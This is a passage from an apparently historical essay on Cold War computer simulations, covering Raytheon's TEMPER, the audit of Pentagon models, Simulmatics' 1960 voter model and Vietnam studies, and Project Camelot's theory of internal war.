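In TEMPER, a slight cooling of an alliance and an almost complete break produce the same threat, and a complete break produces none. Raytheon deliberately designed the formula this way, reasoning that a government pays less attention to an alliance it can no longer mend and concentrates on those it can still save. This reasoning explains military fear poorly, since losing an ally is a common reason to rearm, though it may describe how diplomats decide where to spend their time. Raytheon offered no historical case alongside the formula to support it.

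Under another equation, a neutral moved toward a neighboring bloc to seem friendly if the bloc wanted its land, threatened it and outnumbered its forces by three to one. The neutral's existing alignment with the bloc, *A*, rose by (1 − *A*) × tanh(*A* + 0.025), where tanh is a function that nearly equals its input when the input is small and levels off below 1 as the input grows. An alignment of 0.2 would rise by about 0.18, to 0.38.

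Finland behaved rather like this in 1948, when it signed a treaty with the Soviet Union, but Norway, facing Soviet pressure a year later, joined NATO. A separate routine in TEMPER could draw a neutral toward a bloc that sent it military aid, but the pressure rule worked in only one direction. An analyst who used the program to study whether threatening a neutral would win it over or drive it away would therefore have partly assumed the answer.

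The theory volume also contradicts itself. In one place, a government accepts public information about a rival at face value and averages secret intelligence with its earlier estimate. Four pages later the rule is reversed, and governments accept intelligence in full and average public information. Suppose a government credits a rival with 100 units of military force and a spy reports 200. The new estimate is 150 under the first rule and 200 under the second. The difference could decide whether a simulated government rates itself as weaker than its rival.

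The text and the equation for perception are also inconsistent. In the text, the program distorts the true figure, but the definition accompanying the equation has it distort the government's previous estimate. A program that followed the definition would keep distorting its old estimates without ever correcting them against the facts. The code presumably did one or the other, but a Pentagon analyst could not have told which from the manual.

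Small errors could also compound, because each week's output was the next week's input. An uncapped quantity that grew 1 percent too fast each week would be about 61 percent too large after one 48-week year, and TEMPER could run for ten years. Many of its political variables had upper and lower limits, which kept them from growing indefinitely but did not make them accurate. Raytheon itself warned that a badly prepared map and set of relationships would produce "unrealistic events" and become less valid as simulated time passed.

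### An evaluation by competitors

The Joint War Games Agency asked for an outside opinion of TEMPER's political parts. In *TEMPER as a Model of International Relations*, Pool, White and colleagues (1966) judged the main assumptions by how far research had validated them and whether they were relevant to crisis management and the Pentagon's actual decisions. They also reviewed the political equations and computer routines. They recommended dropping some routines and changing or combining others, correcting errors and ambiguities, and simplifying the model's propositions.

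Their most radical proposal was to break TEMPER up into smaller models, each covering part of an international crisis, which people would use interactively while they worked through the problem. Time-shared computers, such as MIT's, had recently made this practical. The change would have restored the human judgment that Raytheon had removed. An analyst who saw a simulated government barely react to the loss of its chief ally could stop and question the formula before the program used the result to simulate another year.

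The evaluators still saw promise in computer simulation. They praised some of TEMPER's features and called it "potentially a powerful device" for studying international relations. One of them, the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, had helped found the Simulmatics Corporation, which sold its own computer simulations. Simulmatics stood to benefit from a verdict that TEMPER needed rebuilding but the general approach was promising, because it faulted a rival's product while keeping the customer interested in buying simulations.

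The verdict may still be right, since any reader can see the contradictions in Raytheon's manual, and smaller models are easier to check. But the praise deserves more suspicion than the criticism. The evaluation examined the model's assumptions and code, and a favorable view of the model's potential was no substitute for a record of successful forecasts.

### What the Pentagon had in stock

In 1970 and 1971 Martin Shubik and Garry Brewer, who had criticized both free and formal political games, investigated the rest of the Pentagon's models. They worked with the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditing agency, which the House Appropriations Committee had asked to look into military gaming. Their report, *Models, Simulations, and Games* (1972), identified about 450 models in active use. They sent a 70-page questionnaire about a sample of these to the people the armed services thought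 knew them best, and received usable answers on 132 models. The sample favored larger and more heavily used models and overrepresented the Army's.

| | Models, out of 132 |
|---|---|
| Main purpose political or diplomatic | 1 |
| Documentation "excellent" or "very good," according to respondents | 56 |
| Generally transferable to another site | 24 |
| Reviewed by outside professionals | 65 |
| Known to have produced at least one briefing | 61 |

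Most of the models evaluated weapons or compared the sizes and types of forces. Only eight relied mainly on "soft" data or combined it with harder numbers. The single political model had cost more than $500,000, while a political game for senior Pentagon officials seldom cost more than $10,000, not counting the players' time. Shubik and Brewer suspected that the military was modeling what it could easily count and mostly overlooking the rest. Political models like TEMPER were rare, but the habits of the people who built and bought the other models help explain how a model could go into service with little testing.

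Respondents graded their own documentation, and Shubik and Brewer found several of the grades too generous. A stricter test of documentation is whether another team can use it to run the model, and respondents themselves reported that fewer than one model in five was generally transferable. Military secrecy was not the main obstacle, since 72 percent of the models were unclassified once the data had been removed. Only one had appeared in a journal or book, so outside scholars had little chance to find mistakes.

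The answers on validation were weaker still, partly because the questions were about the models' input data. Modelers had checked the data by several good methods for about 14 percent of the models, and by less thorough ones for another 28 percent. Checking inputs is necessary, but it does not show that a model's predictions match events. A weapons model could have the correct range for every missile and still predict the wrong winner of a battle. About 45 percent of the models had never had a sensitivity test, in which modelers rerun a model with different inputs to see which ones matter.

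Outside review seemed to be getting rarer. Experts had reviewed 59 percent of the models begun in 1966 and 1967, but only 39 percent of those begun in 1971 and 1972. Some of the difference may be because the newer models had had less time to be reviewed. The services also differed widely, with the Air Force reporting reviews for only 5 of its 26 models and the Navy for 21 of its 36.

It was harder to find out whether anyone used the results. Shubik and Brewer's respondents reported no briefings for 15 models, or 11 percent, and did not know whether there had been any for another 56. These figures don't support Shubik and Brewer's statement that nearly half the models had never produced a briefing. The respondents were supposed to be the best-informed people available, yet about a fifth of them were also unsure what their model was for or did not answer the question. Briefings were commonly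 given to the project's own staff, an immediate superior or a few senior officers in charge of studies. Shubik and Brewer could not trace what those officers did with the information.

Costs were no better documented, and respondents could not or would not estimate the total for 25 of the 132 models. Shubik and Brewer used the other answers to estimate that the whole inventory had cost $130 million to $140 million. They thought large simulations had been easy to sell because the models looked reasonable and supplied plenty of material for impressive briefings, which could make arguments for a favored weapon look scientific.

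About 57 percent of the people responsible for the models thought that outside review boards would do harm, and many believed they could provide all the review their models needed. Shubik and Brewer doubted that they could. Three years later, in *An Analyst's View of the Uses and Abuses of Modeling for Decisionmaking* (1975), Brewer still considered it an open question whether policymakers used such models at all. He wrote that the buyers lacked the training to know what they were getting from the experts, who did not know or care enough about the buyers.

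## The Simulmatics Corporation: voters, Vietnam and riots

Ithiel de Sola Pool, who evaluated TEMPER for the Pentagon in 1966, had by then spent seven years helping to sell simulations for the Simulmatics Corporation, whose research board he chaired. The company began by simulating American voters rather than foreign governments, which gave it two advantages over Raytheon. Pollsters had been surveying voters for years, and anyone could check a model against the results of each election.

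Edward Greenfield, the advertising man impressed by UNIVAC's election-night broadcast, opened the company's New York office on February 18, 1959. Its name combined "simulation" and "automatic," according to History News Network's *How the Simulmatics Corporation Invented the Future*, an excerpt from a magazine article by the historian Jill Lepore. Greenfield's previous firm had worked on Adlai Stevenson's losing 1956 campaign, and he wanted to help the Democrats win back the White House. Besides Pool, he recruited the social scientist William McPhee and the computer scientist Alex Bernstein, according to Digital Trends' *The birth of big data*, which draws on Lepore's book *If Then* (2020).

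Bunk's *How the Simulmatics Corporation Invented the Future*, another excerpt from Lepore's article, quotes Greenfield and Pool's pitch. They imagined a Democratic candidate wondering whether to give a strong civil rights speech in the Deep South. Their model would predict how each of 1,000 groups of voters would react, then add up the effects in each state based on how many members of each group lived there. It might show, for example, that the speech would lose the party 2 to 3 percent of the vote in Southern states it would carry anyway, but gain it half a percent in a crucial Northern one.

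UNIVAC had only projected a vote count from early returns, whereas Greenfield and Pool were offering to predict a speech's effect before anyone gave it.

### An electorate made of old polls

The company built its model of the electorate from existing Gallup and Roper interviews going back to 1952. More than 100,000 people had answered these surveys, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The People Machine*. The team sorted them into 480 voter types, each defined by a combination of traits that included party. Digital Trends gives the example of Midwestern, rural, Protestant women with lower incomes.

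The team then sorted the survey questions into 52 clusters by subject, such as McCarthyism and the hydrogen bomb. The result was in effect a table of 24,960 cells, recording where each of the 480 types stood on each of the 52 subjects. Punching the cards took a very long time, but the team could then run a question through the model and get results in about 40 minutes.

Next the team used the voter types to estimate the vote in each state. National polls interview too few people in most states to give reliable results for any one of them, so the team estimated how many voters of each type lived in a state and combined the types in those proportions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has only three types. Half its voters belong to a type in which 60 percent favor the Democrat, 30 percent to a type in which 40 percent favor him, and 20 percent to a type in which 70 percent favor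 him. Without polling the state, the team would estimate his share as 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 70, or 56 percent.

This makes efficient use of old surveys, and pollsters today use more refined versions of it. But it works only if people of one type behave alike wherever they live. A poor Protestant farm woman in Ohio had to be a fair stand-in for one in Minnesota, even though the traits do not capture differences in local parties, newspapers and candidates.

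The 100,000 interviews also provided limited data on each voter type, about 208 interviews if divided evenly. If half of those 208 people held an opinion, the estimate would have a sampling margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. Pollsters do not ask every question in every survey, so many estimates must have relied on fewer people. With a tenth as many answers, the margin would be about 21 points.

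Some of these errors cancel out when the types are combined into a state. But a state made up of fifty equally sized types, each with 208 interviews, would still have a margin of error of about one point, and Greenfield and Pool had promised to detect a gain of half a point. Even that margin holds only if everyone answered the relevant question and if their answers show how they would react to a speech, which no poll had tested.

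Combining surveys from different years caused a further problem because opinions change. *Election Simulation* (1965), a critique of the project in a European sociology journal, notes that the level of responses varied over time, but that tests gave some indication of a regular pattern across voter types. If opinion shifts by a similar amount in every type, an old survey can still show which types are more favorable than others, but it is a poor guide to how many people are favorable now. A candidate in a close election needs to know both.

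### Party against religion

The best-known use of the model concerned John F. Kennedy's religion. No Catholic had been president, and his campaign wanted to know how much the issue could hurt him. Millions of voters had to weigh their party against their religion. A Protestant Democrat might hesitate to vote for a Catholic, while a Catholic Republican might be tempted to. McPhee had studied such conflicts in *Voting* (1954), a survey he co-wrote on how people in one American town made up their minds.

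The team wrote different equations for different combinations of party and religion. For Protestant Republicans, whose party and religion did not conflict, it started from how they had voted in 1956. For voters whose party and religion did conflict, it had to decide how many would vote for the other party.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the method. An analyst starts with 1,000 voters of one type, Protestant Democrats from the rural Midwest. In an ordinary election, 80 percent prefer the Democrat and 20 percent of each side stay home, so the Democrat gets 640 votes and the Republican 160. In this example, surveys indicate that a quarter of these voters would refuse to vote for a Catholic. The analyst therefore moves a quarter of the 800 who prefer the Democrat, or 200, to Richard Nixon, which leaves Kennedy with 600 supporters and Nixon with 400. The analyst also assumes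 that people who feel torn are more likely to stay home, and raises the share who do so to 40 percent. Kennedy then gets 360 votes and Nixon 240.

The same procedure can be applied to 1,000 Catholic Republicans, of whom 90 percent normally prefer the Republican. If a third of those 900 switch to Kennedy and 40 percent of the group stay home, the two types compare like this:

| | Democratic lead in an ordinary election | Kennedy's lead with religion as an issue | Change |
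|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Protestant Democrats | +480 | +120 | −360 |
| 1,000 Catholic Republicans | −640 | −120 | +520 |

With these numbers, Kennedy gains from the religious issue in any state with at least 70 Catholic Republicans for every 100 Protestant Democrats, and loses in the others. The effect on the electoral vote therefore depends on where each type of voter lives, which would be hard to work out from a national poll. Catholics were concentrated in the industrial states of the Northeast and Midwest, which had many electoral votes.

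The arithmetic was sound, but much of the result depended on the analysts' own estimates. If only a sixth of the Catholic Republicans in the example switched, Kennedy's gain from them would be 340 instead of 520, and the issue would hurt him in a state with equal numbers of the two types. People who tell a pollster they would never vote for a Catholic may also vote for one anyway if he is their own party's candidate.

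*Election Simulation* points out a less obvious assumption. The equation for Protestant Republicans used 1956, the year of Dwight Eisenhower's landslide, as its base, and so it included an attraction to Nixon. Eisenhower was a victorious general with unusual personal appeal, and the equation in effect credited some of that appeal to Nixon, his vice president. The choice of base year thus built in an estimate of how much voters liked Nixon, without anyone entering a figure for it.

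### The advice to Kennedy

In August 1960, the company told the Kennedy campaign that "the net worst has been done" on the religious issue, according to a 1968 article quoted in The Saturday Evening Post. The company reasoned that voters who would not accept a Catholic had mostly left Kennedy already. If the attacks on his faith became bitter, he would gain Catholics and other people who disliked open prejudice. The company concluded that "it makes no sense to brush the religious issue under the rug." Its other main recommendation was a strong position on civil rights.

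Kennedy did confront the issue of his religion on September 12, when he told a televised meeting of Protestant ministers in Houston that he believed in an absolute separation of church and state. But by then he had been successfully using the company's recommended strategy for months. In the spring he had spoken openly about his religion while campaigning in heavily Protestant West Virginia, and he won the primary there in May.

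The accounts of the company's influence come from people with reasons to slant them. In late December 1960, *Harper's Magazine* published an article about the project by Thomas Morgan, who, Digital Trends reports, did publicity for Simulmatics as well as freelance journalism. *Before Google and Facebook*, Mnookin's review of Lepore's book, summarizes the article as the story of a top-secret "People Machine" that had orchestrated Kennedy's narrow victory. Yet even Morgan wrote that nobody knew what influence the simulation had on Kennedy's handling of religion after August 25. He thought it might at most have given "some psychological support" to advisers who already agreed with it.

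The Kennedy campaign had the opposite motive. It had decided to deny using Simulmatics, according to History News Network. The journalist Theodore White, who was close to the campaign, opened his bestselling account of the election by rejecting the idea that politics could be left to "great impersonal computers." He did not name the company. Decades later Stephen Schlesinger, whose father had worked for Kennedy, acknowledged that the campaign had received some of the company's reports but argued that Kennedy's team was shrewd enough to have made the same choices without them.

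Morgan's admission carries the most weight because it went against his employer's interest. The Computer History Museum's *IF/THEN* also concludes that the effect on the election was overstated. Kennedy won the popular vote by about 113,000 out of more than 68 million, so nearly anything that helped him a little could have decided the election. This made it easy to credit the computer with his win, and no one could prove that it hadn't made the difference.

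### How good was the forecast?

Pool later published the project as a book, *Candidates, Issues, and Strategies*, with the psychologist Robert Abelson and the political scientist Samuel Popkin. They compared the simulation with the actual vote in 32 Northern states and reported a correlation of 0.82, which means the simulation accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in Kennedy's vote among those states.

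The obvious baseline, a repeat of the 1956 result, did much worse. Across the Northern states, Kennedy's share of the vote correlates with Stevenson's 1956 share at only about 0.4. Stevenson had won just under 42 percent in both Rhode Island and South Dakota, but Kennedy won nearly 64 percent in heavily Catholic Rhode Island and less than 42 percent in South Dakota. A model that took account of religion therefore had an advantage in 1960, and Simulmatics deserves credit for recognizing this before the election.

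Correlation does not show whether predictions are too high or too low overall, so the evaluation also needs a measure of error. If the model had put Kennedy ten points lower in every state, the correlation would still have been 0.82, but the simulated Kennedy would have lost badly. One such measure is the root-mean-square error, a kind of average miss that gives large misses more weight. Pool wrote in a February 1965 letter, cited in *Election Simulation*, that weighting each state by its electoral votes did not substantially change the correlation or the error. The fit therefore did not depend on small states with little effect on the outcome.

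National polls were better than the Simulmatics simulation at estimating the candidates' overall share of the vote. Gallup's last survey before the election gave Kennedy 51 percent to Nixon's 49, about one point from the result, but it could not show which states the votes would come from. A campaign manager deciding where to send the candidate would have had some use for both the polls and the simulation.

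A more demanding baseline would have been a formula with two inputs, a state's vote in 1956 and the percentage of its people who were Catholic. Anyone with an almanac and a desk calculator could have tried it. If it came close to 0.82, the 480 voter types had added little for this purpose. There is some reason to suspect this, because the Simulmatics team found that the influences on voting mostly added up. Being Catholic, for instance, would shift a voter's preference by much the same amount whether the voter was rich or poor. *Election Simulation* notes an exception, which is that party could change the effect of other traits on issues where party made a large difference. To the extent that influences add up, an analyst needs only one number for each trait instead of one for each of hundreds of combinations.

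The result falls somewhere between a forecast and a retrodiction. The team drew on surveys taken before the election and gave the campaign its findings in August, so it had not fitted the model to the returns. But the August simulation described what would happen if religion dominated the campaign, so a wrong map would have counted against it only if religion had in fact done so. The team also calculated the correlation after the votes were in, when it could have emphasized whichever scenario looked best.

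The simulation had succeeded in predicting differences between states, which was much less than the sales pitch had promised. Nobody could observe how Kennedy would have done if he had avoided talking about religion. He would have done better in Rhode Island than in South Dakota either way, so the correlation could be high even if the company's advice was wrong. The 32 states also did not include the Deep South, where Greenfield and Pool had set their example of the civil rights speech. Officials there kept most Black citizens from voting, and many white Democrats were at odds with their national party.

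The new edition of *Candidates, Issues, and Strategies*, reviewed by Wallace (1966), also covered a harder test, the 1964 contest between Lyndon Johnson and Barry Goldwater. The previous election's results were an even worse guide that year. Goldwater, who had voted against the Civil Rights Act, won five Deep South states and his home state of Arizona, while Vermont chose a Democrat for president for the first time. Religion, the main subject of the 1960 simulation, no longer divided the candidates' supporters in the same way, so the team had to consider other issues.

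Running the model on a second election was better science than relying on the first alone. But choosing the issues is a large part of the forecast. A modeler who decides, after watching the campaign, that civil rights matters more than religion has added a judgment that did not come from the survey data. Readers of the book also saw the simulation after they knew the result, so it was weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance.

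The company's commercial work around the same election went poorly. Digital Trends reports that *The New York Times* hired it to interpret the 1964 returns as they came in, then canceled the contract after faulty trial runs. Greenfield also wanted to simulate consumers for advertisers, as he had simulated voters, but the model needed the ad agencies' data. Agencies such as BBDO preferred to keep their data and build their own models.

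### From voters to villagers

The Pentagon became a more dependable customer. According to Spicer's *The People Machine* (2020), Simulmatics earned money from ARPA contracts in most years. One line of work was content analysis, in which researchers counted words and themes in a country's newspapers and broadcasts, looking for signs of a coming revolution.

The company's largest foreign effort was in South Vietnam, where ARPA wanted help against the communist insurgency. Pool believed that social scientists could predict such rebellions and stop them before they happened. Researchers had to start by interviewing villagers, because the company could not apply its election model there. It had no archive of 100,000 Vietnamese interviews to sort into types, and no series of free elections to test the results against.

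In *The Best-Laid Schemes* (1976), Seymour Deitchman, the Pentagon official who guided ARPA's social research overseas, gives the sponsor's side of what followed. By 1967 protests against the war were making it hard for universities to accept military contracts. Simulmatics offered a way around this, because professors could join a private company for a particular study without involving their universities. Spicer describes the company less kindly, as a shell that hid academics' military work from the public. The two descriptions are compatible, since ARPA valued the arrangement partly because it avoided controversy on campus.

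ARPA signed a substantial contract with Simulmatics for several studies, and disputes began almost at once. Government auditors objected to the style and cost of the villa the company had rented in Saigon. Researchers moved money between studies as their interests changed, so ARPA had trouble finding out what it was paying for. A professor who later produced an excellent study wanted to hire his wife, a qualified psychologist, and his son, a college student. The request went to the Pentagon's director of defense research, who approved the wife and refused the son.

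A more serious dispute was about who would do the work. ARPA thought it was buying months of eminent scholars' time in Vietnam. Many of the scholars had planned a few short trips to supervise junior researchers, as they would have done at home. As a result, junior researchers often met Vietnamese officials and villagers in place of the experts whose knowledge and contacts had justified the contract.

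The army also wanted to know in advance whom the researchers would see and why, because it had to provide aircraft and sometimes an escort, and American officials worried about offending the Vietnamese government. Researchers thought "he might be a useful source of information" was reason enough for a visit, but the officers monitoring the contract did not always agree. Meanwhile, some researchers talked freely to reporters in Saigon, and Congress's auditors began looking into ARPA's overseas projects.

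### What the Vietnam studies found

The scientific problems were evident in a Simulmatics study of how villagers' knowledge, attitudes and behavior changed when the government put television sets in their villages. Digital Trends recounts that the company wrote long questionnaires in English and hired Vietnamese interviewers to translate them. The interviewers found that the questions made little sense in Vietnamese, and nobody had told them what the research was for. One assessment concluded that the company could not answer its research question without investigating every aspect of Vietnamese life. Lepore writes that some people at ARPA saw the research as "a way to study nothing at all."

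Deitchman, who does not name the contractor, describes a study of village television in Vietnam that went wrong for a simpler reason. The researchers surveyed villages before the sets were due to arrive and planned to return afterward, but the officials distributing the sets sent them to other places. The plan also lacked a comparison group of villages without television. If villagers' opinion of the government had improved, the researchers could not have told whether this was because of television or because the fighting had moved away.

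These failures were common in wartime research. Deitchman cites a 1968 review by the psychologist Eugene Webb, who examined most of the studies done in Vietnam and found that in all but one or two, the researchers had paid little or no attention to basic research design. Almost nobody checked translations by having a second person translate the Vietnamese questions back into English. Villagers could also guess that an interviewer was connected to the government, and they had good reason to give safe answers.

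One Simulmatics study was much better. Phillip Worchel, a psychologist at the University of Texas, investigated why some South Vietnamese village militia units fought well and others badly. The American military command had asked for the study, and Deitchman considered it one of the few in Vietnam with a fairly rigorous design. Even so, it seemed likely to be filed away and ignored. In October 1967 Deitchman happened to discuss the militias with General William Westmoreland, the American commander, who had not seen the report. Westmoreland had a copy the next day. Reforms of the militia system followed over the next few months, and the units began to perform better.

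Deitchman would like to believe that the report contributed, but he admits that the time was right, because the Americans were putting much more effort into pacification generally. He also mentions an earlier report on the same subject by Jeanne Mintz, a social scientist at an Army research office. She interviewed 70 or 80 Americans back from Vietnam and found problems with pay, training and leadership. Her conclusions were much the same as Worchel's three years later, but the Pentagon had done nothing with them. Worchel's careful methods gave officials better grounds for believing the findings, but a chance conversation with the right general seems to have mattered more.

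Pool proposed an even more important study, and Westmoreland turned it down. From scattered conversations, most of the social scientists who talked with villagers had come to believe that bombing and shelling villages hurt the Saigon government more, through lost loyalty, than it hurt the Viet Cong through lost fighters. Pool wanted to test this with extensive interviews, compare the results with what the attacks achieved militarily, and suggest changes to the rules about when American forces could fire. Deitchman thought the plan might have been impossible to carry out, but he considered the subject important enough to justify a small trial. Westmoreland told them that it was not a matter for study.

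Pool deserves credit for being willing to ask a question his sponsor did not want answered. The refusal limited what any model of Vietnamese opinion could include, because ARPA could pay researchers to measure the effect of its television sets on a village, but nobody was going to measure the effect of the army's bombs.

ARPA eventually canceled the contract. Deitchman judged that it had by then produced "one or two reports of unquestioned substance and value." Others were scientifically doubtful or had drawn objections from officials, and some remained unfinished although the money had run out. He attributed the failure largely to bureaucracy and to a clash between academic and military cultures. He had approved of the experiment and liked many of the people, so this explanation was comfortable for him. His own account of the research suggests that the studies would have been weak even without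 the auditors' complaints about the villa.

### Riots at home

When riots broke out in Black neighborhoods of many American cities in the mid-1960s, the company offered to predict those too. Its researchers had gone to Vietnam to anticipate a rebellion, and they now hoped to anticipate riots in places such as Rochester, New York. Digital Trends describes the founders as white liberals who had raised money for civil rights, but the company came to focus more on stopping the riots than on their causes.

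Riots are hard to forecast. The Kerner Commission, which President Johnson appointed to investigate them, counted 164 disorders in the first nine months of 1967 but classed only eight as major. The conditions it blamed, including segregated housing, unemployment and abusive policing, existed in far more than eight cities. Even if a list of the 100 cities with the worst conditions had included all eight, the other 92 would have been false alarms. The date is even harder to predict, because the incident that set off a riot was often an ordinary police action of a kind that usually did not cause one.

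The company did supply the commission with information on a different question, how the news media had responded to the riots. Researchers can study this by collecting and counting what newspapers and broadcasters reported, without predicting anything.

The commission's recommendations did not depend on forecasting either. It warned that the country was becoming two societies, "one black, one white," and called for large programs to deal with the causes. Johnson did not fund them. Officials already knew which neighborhoods had bad housing and few jobs. A computer forecast of which one would riot first could have helped them decide where to send the police, but it would have been of little other use.

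By the end of the 1960s, the company had lost most of the customers it had hoped for. Students protested against its military research and against Pool personally, but he was unmoved. He wrote to his son that there was no point in arguing, because he had access to information that his son could not have. Simulmatics was bankrupt by August 1970.

### A forerunner or a dead end

The company's reputation grew well beyond its results. The *Harper's* article drew widespread criticism, and in 1964 Eugene Burdick, a political scientist and popular novelist, published *The 480*, a novel named after the voter types. Burdick warned of a new political "underworld" of people with calculating machines and computers. He called them "innocent and well-intentioned," but feared that they might transform American politics without meaning to. The plot depended on the computer being effective, which made the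 novel good advertising for Greenfield.

In *If Then*, Lepore argues that Simulmatics anticipated Facebook, Google and Cambridge Analytica, the British firm that used data from tens of millions of Facebook users in political campaigns. Simulmatics' founders believed that with enough data and good enough programs they could predict anyone's behavior and then influence it with targeted messages. Lepore knows that the company mostly failed to do this, but she argues that its mission of collecting data, finding patterns and targeting messages became the mission of countless later businesses.

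Reviewers have objected that the company claimed more than it achieved. Spicer, a curator at the Computer History Museum, thinks its conclusions were probably not very useful for changing behavior at the time. Lepore could accept both criticisms, because an unsuccessful company can still have an influential idea. But she would then need to show how the idea got from Simulmatics to its successors, since anyone with a computer, some survey data and something to sell might have thought of it independently. BBDO's decision to build its own model doesn't settle the question, because the agency may have copied Simulmatics or may have needed only its own data and programmers.

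Simulmatics also differed from Cambridge Analytica in that it had no data on identifiable voters. It reused anonymous polls to estimate how groups would react, and its main advice to Kennedy was about what he should say to the entire country. The Saturday Evening Post contrasts this with the account of Christopher Wylie, who exposed Cambridge Analytica's use of the Facebook data. He said the firm had built psychological profiles of millions of individuals so that it could send each person material chosen to influence them. Even if the profiles were less effective than Wylie believed, this kind of targeting requires a list of real people and a way to reach them, which Simulmatics' table of 480 voter types did not provide.

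In 2026 Fenwick McKelvey, a Canadian scholar of political communication, argued instead that databases and direct mail changed American campaigns and that simulation did not. The way direct mail works supports his argument. A campaign that rents a magazine's subscriber list can send one letter to half the names and a different letter to the other half. Within a few weeks it can count the checks that come back, use the better letter for the next mailing and drop the people who never reply. It does not need a theory of why the letter worked. Simulmatics had a much more ambitious theory of the voter but could not test it this way, because Kennedy could run his campaign only once.

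## Project Camelot and the counterinsurgency games

In 1960 Simulmatics sold the Democrats a model of American voters. Four years later the U.S. Army wanted a much larger model, one of society as a whole that could show whether any developing country was heading for revolution. The Army gave the job to the Special Operations Research Office (SORO), which American University in Washington ran with Army money. SORO called the study Project Camelot. Its director, Theodore Vallance, explained that the name stood for a stable society with "peace and justice for all."

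### A model for any country

SORO set out the plan in several papers between August 1964 and February 1965. In the August paper, the planners called Camelot "a major assault by the social sciences on a pressing national problem" and raised the possibility of "spectacular results" (quoted in Rohde 2007, *Counterinsurgency on Contract*). They wanted to understand the nature of social conflict, what makes it worse, and how different military actions affect its course.

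On December 4 SORO sent scholars it hoped to recruit a shorter description, which Horowitz (1967) reprints in *The Rise and Fall of Project Camelot*. The project would find out whether anyone could build "a general social systems model" to predict and influence political change in developing countries. SORO wanted a procedure for measuring a country's potential for internal war, the social scientists' term for revolution, insurgency and civil war. It also wanted to identify, with more confidence than before, what a government could do to relieve the conditions that led to such wars. The project would also work out what kind of information system the Army would need to keep doing both.

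SORO expected to spend about $1.5 million a year for three or four years, roughly a fifth to a quarter of what the Ford Foundation's Behavioral Sciences Division had given to the whole field in six years. According to Rohde, the planners expected to need 140 person-years of professional work and to produce at least forty reports by July 1968.

In the first year, the staff would build a model from existing research. They would then write 21 case studies of internal wars since 1940, from the Argentine revolution of 1943 to the Turkish coup of 1960, and use them to decide which social conditions mattered. After that, researchers would spend two years studying five countries that seemed open to revolution. By February 1965 the candidates were Bolivia, Colombia, Paraguay, Peru and Venezuela, although SORO was considering replacing two of them with countries in Africa and Asia. A study of one more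 country would be the final test of whether the model could predict anything.

Unlike most modelers of the time, the planners had thought about validation. But all 21 historical cases were internal wars, so the planners could learn what countries in revolt had in common, but not how many peaceful countries had the same features. If 18 of the 21 had fast-growing cities, for example, this would mean little if most peaceful countries did too. The final test was also too small. If the model gave a country a 30 percent chance of revolt within two years, the forecast would be consistent with either revolt or peace.

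A society may also change while researchers are studying it, as Kerry Fosher, an anthropologist who works for the Marine Corps, argues in her foreword to a later edition of Deitchman's memoir. She says a description of the Iraqi city of Fallujah written in 2000 would have been of little use to a Marine there a few years later, because the war had changed how people lived.

SORO hired Rex Hopper, a sociologist from Brooklyn College, to direct Camelot. Hopper had first gone to Latin America as a missionary in the 1920s and had studied revolutions there since the 1930s. He had begun to fear one in the United States, where he thought computers would put so many people out of work that the country might end in "militarized and cybernatized totalitarianism."

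Camelot was officially only a feasibility study, and some of its sponsors had cautious expectations. A member of the State Department's science staff was impressed at a briefing that the Army accepted Camelot might explain only some of the causes of insurgency. One official had told him that predicting half the causes would put them "half way down the road."

### Eckstein's fraction

Much of the theory came from Harry Eckstein, a Princeton political scientist. He had written an essay on anticipating internal war for *Social Science Research and National Security* (Pool, 1963), a report to the Defense Department from a research group at the Smithsonian Institution. Ithiel de Sola Pool of Simulmatics chaired the committee that commissioned the essays.

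Eckstein thought scholars had too many explanations of revolution. Historians had blamed the French Revolution on poverty, the growing wealth of the middle class, bad grain harvests, overabundant wine harvests and the queen's morals, and they could support nearly all of these with facts. General theories contradicted one another too, since some writers blamed internal wars on too little upward social mobility and others on too much. Historians who studied one revolution at a time could never rule out any of these explanations, so Eckstein wanted systematic comparisons of many cases.

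Eckstein separated the "precipitants" of an internal war from its "preconditions." A precipitant is the event that starts the violence, such as a bad harvest or a foolish decision by a ruler. Preconditions are the circumstances that allow such an event to start violence. Eckstein compared the precipitant to turning the wheel of a cigarette lighter, which produces a flame only if the rest of the lighter is in order. He thought most precipitants were one-off events that nobody could anticipate, and he advised officials to concentrate on preconditions.

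This advice was sensible, but following it meant giving up much of what the Army wanted. A country can have the preconditions for revolt for decades without a revolt occurring. Eckstein's approach might identify the countries at risk, but Camelot's planners also hoped to predict when violence would break out. He did allow for one useful warning sign, a long period of economic improvement followed by a sharp setback. This pattern had preceded many internal wars, including the French and Russian revolutions, and the setback hurt more because people had come to expect progress.

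Eckstein summarized his theory as a fraction:

internal war potential = (social change, imbalance, rebels' means of fighting) ÷ (adjustment, repression, unity of the elite, government's means of fighting)

"Imbalance" covers anything that worsens the strains of change, such as a conspiratorial party or a concession the government grants and then withdraws. "Adjustment" covers reforms, distractions and ways of settling disputes. Eckstein admitted this was pseudo-mathematics. He gave no units or weights and said the fraction was only a list of what an analyst should consider.

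An example with invented numbers shows how hard it is to turn it into a real model. Suppose the forces for war in a country and the obstacles to it both total 12, and the government then cracks down on the opposition.

| | Forces for war | Obstacles | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crackdown | 12 | 12 | 1.0 |
| Crackdown adds 3 to repression | 12 | 15 | 0.8 |
| Crackdown also adds 5 to imbalance | 17 | 15 | 1.1 |

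Eckstein thought that effective repression could prevent a revolt, but that clumsy repression taught the opposition to organize in secret and gave it more reason to fight. A model used to advise a government would have to include an advance estimate of the resentment that repression would cause, and nobody knew how to measure it.

The fraction also shows why knowing half the causes would not have let the Army predict war even roughly. An analyst who could measure all the forces for war but none of the obstacles would know that a country was changing fast and that its rebels had guns. Without knowing whether the government could contain them, the analyst could not tell whether the danger was high or low.

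The evidence was also thin. Eckstein listed the countries for which *The New York Times Index* had fewer than five reports of unmistakable internal war from 1946 to 1959, to see what peaceful societies had in common. The list included Angola, Eritrea, Chad and the Dominican Republic along with Sweden and Switzerland. Rebellions began in Angola and Eritrea in 1961 and in Chad in 1965, the year the Dominican Republic had a civil war. Eckstein called his data crude and was not offering the list as a forecast. Still, the low counts were clearly a poor guide to these countries' potential for war, and some of the countries may have looked peaceful because the newspaper had few reporters there.

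Eckstein wanted a large library of coded cases, "perhaps on IBM cards," so that scholars could test their theories. He warned that paying for it would take "an act of faith by someone with a very large stake" in the subject. The next year the Army was ready to fund something similar.

### Exposure in Chile

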